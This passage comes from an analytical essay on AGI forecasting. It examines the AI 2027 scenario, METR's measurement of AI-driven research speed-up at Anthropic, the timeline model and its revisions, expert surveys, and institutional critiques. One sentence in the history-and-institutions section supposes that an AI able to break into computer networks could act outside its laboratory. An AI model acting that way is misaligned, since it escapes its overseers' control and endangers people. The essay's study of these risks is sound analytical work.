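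AI 2027 benefits from presenting a single detailed history, which has to be consistent from one month to the next and which events can show to be wrong. A set of four contrasting futures is harder to test in this way. But the format also encouraged readers to treat the year in the title as a firm prediction. The authors noted in a footnote on the front page that their own median dates were somewhat later, and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

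MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* predicted a backlash if 2027 passed quietly, and wished the scenario had warned of this more prominently. It also noted that nobody connected with the scenario was more than 95 per cent sure of transformative AI even within twenty years. A forecaster who gives the event a 30 per cent chance by the end of 2027 and a 90 per cent chance by 2045 hasn't made a mistake if 2028 begins normally, but will still look foolish if their best-known work is called *AI 2027*.

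The scenario drew criticism early. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which summarises an article in *The Guardian*, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as fiction, but that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had referred to it in an interview. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, at first found it close to fortune-telling but came to recommend it as a thought experiment for organisations. A foresight consultant would probably use it the same way. Professional futurists seem to have played little part in the public argument, which mostly involved AI researchers, forecasters and bloggers.

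The AI Futures Project has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which its staff cite when they call for an international agreement on AI. It is closer than *AI 2027* to the tradition of preferable futures. The two scenarios still don't form the kind of set Dator wanted, because they come from the same people and share most of their assumptions about what machines will be able to do.

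### The timeline model

The date in the story came partly from a forecasting model of when AI would write software better than the best human programmers. One of its main inputs was the *time horizon* of AI models, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at nearly five hours.

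Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. Going from five hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes between eight and nine doublings, or about 35 months. The authors thought that doublings might also get faster, because a system that can manage a month's work may need few new skills to manage a year's. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the same journey takes about 24 months. The total time for all future doublings is then

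4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

So the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years, much as population did on von Foerster's curve. A model with this assumption gives an early date almost regardless of how long the horizon is today.

The pseudonymous writer Titotal made this a main point of a long critique of the model. Even supporters of the scenario respected the critique, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised its rigour in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The project's forecasters also disagreed with each other. FutureSearch, a company that helped with the forecast, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

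In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) largely accept the problem, calling the method serviceable but saying it has huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagree strongly about how much doublings of the time horizon will speed up.

They now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assume that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra 0.5 doubles to 1, then 2, then 4, so the total rises to 2, 3 and then 5. This curve stays finite at every date. However, the method depends on people knowing how much faster they work with AI, and they are poor judges of that.

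### Two years of revisions

The table lists the main forecasts in order. They are for different milestones, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. An *automated coder* is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. A *superhuman AI researcher* could replace the best human research team in the same way.

| When published | What the forecast covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
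| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder, in the new model | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence, in the new model | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all authors | Probably during 2027 |

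*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the previous model did, in large part because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Newspapers reported this as a retreat from 2027. They overstated the size of the retreat by comparing the new model's central estimate with the date in the AI 2027 story, which was earlier than its authors' medians.

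By April the authors were returning to shorter timelines, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder more than a year earlier. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one of the authors listed evidence that could change the forecast again, above all good studies of uplift. Naming such evidence in advance is better practice than most singularity forecasters have managed. Seven months later METR published something close to what they had asked for.

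### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Good's argument depends on machines helping to make better machines. For most of the argument's history, that premise was a guess about the future, but researchers can now try to measure it.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

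The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR was confident that the company had not simply scaled up its computing power faster, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

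The result is less certain than these figures suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises weaknesses that METR itself listed. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR added that the figure could instead be too low if automation spreads to more of the research.

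METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement instead of the data, on a question where METR says the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

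In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. It had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey earlier in the year, objecting to the number of people surveyed, the framing and the coarseness of the questions (METR, 2026).

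A 12-fold speedup for individuals and a 2-fold speedup for the company are less inconsistent than they look. If AI makes 45 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other 55 per cent, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole job takes 0.55 + 0.45/12, or about 0.59, of the old time. The company then moves only 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI made that 45 per cent instantaneous, the company would move only 1.8 times as fast, so further acceleration depends on whether AI can take over the rest.

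An intelligence explosion also requires machines that can come up with good new ideas without human help, which a faster programming assistant can't do. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers told METR that their progress came mainly from working with AI's help rather than from fully autonomous AI contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

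Google executives describe a similar process at their company. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter, quotes the co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that Google was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was speeding up training and releases. These remarks are weaker evidence than METR's report, because a company can release models more often without progressing faster, and executives have a reason to impress shareholders.

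### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI alone had raised the rate of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. The figure follows from METR's numbers, in which progress was 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

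All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

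They supported the new forecast with several calculations. Extending the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. They also restricted their existing model to the simulated histories in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In these, the superhuman researcher arrives around February 2027.

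Nearly all the data comes from one company over about a year, and much of it comes from METR's report or from the staff themselves, so these are not separate confirmations. The filtered model has a further problem, because when fewer than 4 per cent of a model's histories match an observation, either the model or the observation may be wrong.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up. She thinks an investigation like METR's would report one 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. After reading the report, she should believe in the speed-up with a probability of

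(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25.

That is a large change, but it is far from the certainty that the filter assumes. The authors also had other evidence and treat the filtered result as one input among several. They say they reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had failed, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the repaired version.

An explosion also requires the pace of progress to keep increasing, which a single measured speed-up can't establish. If the pace doubles once and then holds steady, three years bring six years of progress at the old rate, compared with fourteen (2 + 4 + 8) if it doubles every year. Cotra (2026) states this condition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds.

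Other forecasters changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought anyone shocked by the report should have listened to the companies months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

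People can check the new forecast soon, on 1 January 2028, which is a strength. Its weak point is the exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, so the forecast should specify now how much slowing would cancel it.

### Four ways to date AGI

RAND's forecasting work is more modest today than when Helmer and Gordon promised a general theory of prediction there. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the methods for forecasting AGI but did not predict a date. Language models wrote most of the review's first drafts, while the human researchers set the direction, checked the facts and revised the text.

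The table summarises the four methods they focus on. The weaknesses in the last two rows are also based on the earlier history of such forecasts.

| Method | How it works | Central estimate | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Researchers give dates or probabilities | 2047, in a 2023 survey | The wording changes the answer by decades |
| Prediction platform | Many forecasters answer, and earn points or money for accuracy | About 2033, in early 2026 | The question has to be narrower than AGI |
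| Compute model | Analysts estimate when computers will be powerful enough, for example to match the brain | About 2030, with updated trends | Power may not be all that is missing |
| Trend extrapolation | Analysts extend a measured trend, such as the time horizon | Depends on the trend and the threshold | The trend can bend |

The wording of the question strongly affected researchers' forecasts in the 2023 survey. Their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Slow adoption may explain some of the gap, but it's hard to see why machines that do everything better would need another 69 years to take over the work. The size of the gap suggests that many respondents had no stable view to report.

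All the estimates have moved earlier. The survey median was 2060 a year before, and forecasters on the platform Metaculus had expected AGI around 2070 when asked in 2020. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are not very independent, because Metaculus users read the surveys, survey respondents read the news, and all of them saw ChatGPT.

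Sarma and colleagues found several gaps in the field. Too few forecasts have reached their dates for anyone to know which forecasters are reliable. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and outsiders rarely test the most influential models. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, so that governments prepare for a range of futures and set triggers for changing their plans, such as the automation of more than half of AI research. This advice has been familiar in foresight since the 1970s, but here it comes from people who work on AI forecasting.

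They also write that science fiction has shown predictive value for sudden change, because novelists explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. The examples are good, but they prove little without a count of the misses, and the novelists *Playboy* consulted in 1963 made plenty of wrong predictions. Fiction is more useful for noticing possibilities that no trend line contains. *AI 2027* combines trend lines with fiction, using the trends to set the timing of invented events.

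### How accurate the forecasts have been

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast for 2029, 24 years ahead, fits the pattern. Sarma and colleagues caution that the data set is small. The pattern is no argument against *AI 2027*, which forecast only two or three years ahead.

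The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether argument could bring forecasters closer to agreement. Its 169 participants included 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. After months of discussion and rewards for persuasive reasoning, the median AI expert still gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 per cent. The two groups barely changed their estimates, unlike Delphi panels, which critics suspect of agreeing too easily.

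Nobody can score the tournament's extinction forecasts yet, but some of its shorter-term questions have answers. One asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given about a 2 per cent chance and the AI experts about 9 per cent. Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters did worse despite their better general record.

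Experts also disagree widely about single milestones. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If AI solves one of the problems by 2040, the optimists will score 0.04 and the pessimists 0.49. If it does not, the optimists will score 0.66 and the pessimists 0.09, although a single question is far too little evidence to rank anyone.

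*AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. Its authors found that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. The uplift from AI, which matters more to the scenario, was at only 17 per cent of the prediction. AI companies' revenue was at 80 per cent and has since exceeded the prediction. If METR is right, the AI-driven speed-up is now ahead of the scenario too. However, METR measured the pace of a whole company's progress, while the earlier score concerned uplift, so the reversal may be smaller than it appears.

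In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this forecast testable and was sceptical of the date. Only a few months remain, and excellent results in mathematics alone would not fulfil the forecast, because it covers most disciplines.

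Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year ago they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how the result would affect the stock market. Governments deciding what to do about AGI mostly need answers to conditional questions.

### History and institutions

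Many objections to these forecasts have little to do with the quality of the models. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society disagree mostly about history and philosophy. They call the two sides *transformationalists* and *skeptics*. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Fisher and Severini say the sides differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes.

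In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Adams reached almost the same date as von Foerster, half a century earlier and from different data.

Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in transformation reinforces itself, because anyone who expects a decisive technology wants to have it first. They argue that knowing how today's systems work doesn't qualify anyone to judge the long-run course of history, so a wider range of people should count as experts on AI's future. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed his own worry about extinction to being mildly depressed.

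They are right about forecasts like Kurzweil's, which run for decades and rest on a theory of progress. The argument is weaker against a forecast for next year. Whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a factual question, and a historian has no special advantage in answering it. A historian could still help with what comes afterwards, since *AI 2027* depends on guesses about how governments and rivals would behave.

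Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between these camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, because these change more slowly than the technology. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They therefore want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

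They have some historical support. Research cited by Sarma and colleagues shows that American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to become much more productive. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it enters everyday use, and when it affects society. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, made a similar point about *AI 2027* in the article HotNews.ro summarises, stressing the inertia of the real world.

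*AI 2027* offers a possible reply, because its intelligence explosion would happen inside one company, where there is much less inertia. A hospital may need ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI laboratory can use its latest model the same afternoon. Slow institutions would delay the benefits of superintelligence but not its arrival, and a machine that could break into computer networks could act outside the laboratory before any hospital adopted it. Kapoor and his colleagues can respond better with the gap they describe, because choosing a research direction is an open-ended task. If machines remain poor at it, the explosion will stall inside the laboratory as well.

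The two sides therefore make different predictions for the next few years. The case for an intelligence explosion will become much stronger if AI closes the gap on open-ended tasks and companies' progress keeps accelerating. If test scores rise sharply but people still supply nearly all the new ideas, Kapoor's group will have been right about research laboratories as well as hospitals.

### A search engine for the future

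Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose pooling everyone's forecasts instead of relying on a few groups. They fear a "singularity crisis" in which runaway AI, economic growth and climate damage reach their limits in the same period. They base their argument about growth on research on cities, whose output rises faster than their population. If doubling a city's population multiplies its output by 2.2, output per person rises by about 10 per cent. If that extra output also speeds up growth, the city is on a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They admit that a link between this pattern and the growth of AI is plausible but not established.

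Anyone, including an AI system, could register a prediction on the proposed platform with a date, a probability, conditions and evidence. Software would link predictions that depend on one another and combine them into several possible histories. Users could ask for the most likely future or supply their own assumptions and see what follows. As events occurred, the platform would reward accurate forecasters and those whose predictions had helped them. It would regularly remove forecasts that had failed or no longer made sense, and start again from the current state of the world.

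Zhang and colleagues thus try to provide both testable forecasts and multiple alternative futures, and their interface would label which is which. Some of their promises are impossible to keep, however. One sample question is about the weather in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050. Small disturbances make the weather on a particular day unpredictable more than a few weeks ahead, so even a large number of forecasters could only describe a typical July evening.

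Rewarding forecasters is harder, because few would want to wait until 2050 to be paid. The platform would therefore give provisional scores, partly by comparing forecasters with one another. That gives people a reason to predict what others will predict. Delphi has long been criticised for encouraging similar conformity, and here forecasters would also have a financial incentive to conform. Zhang and colleagues propose keeping provisional scores separate from verified ones. They also recognise that a widely used forecast could change the future it describes, and want users to be able to challenge a predicted world or build a rival version.
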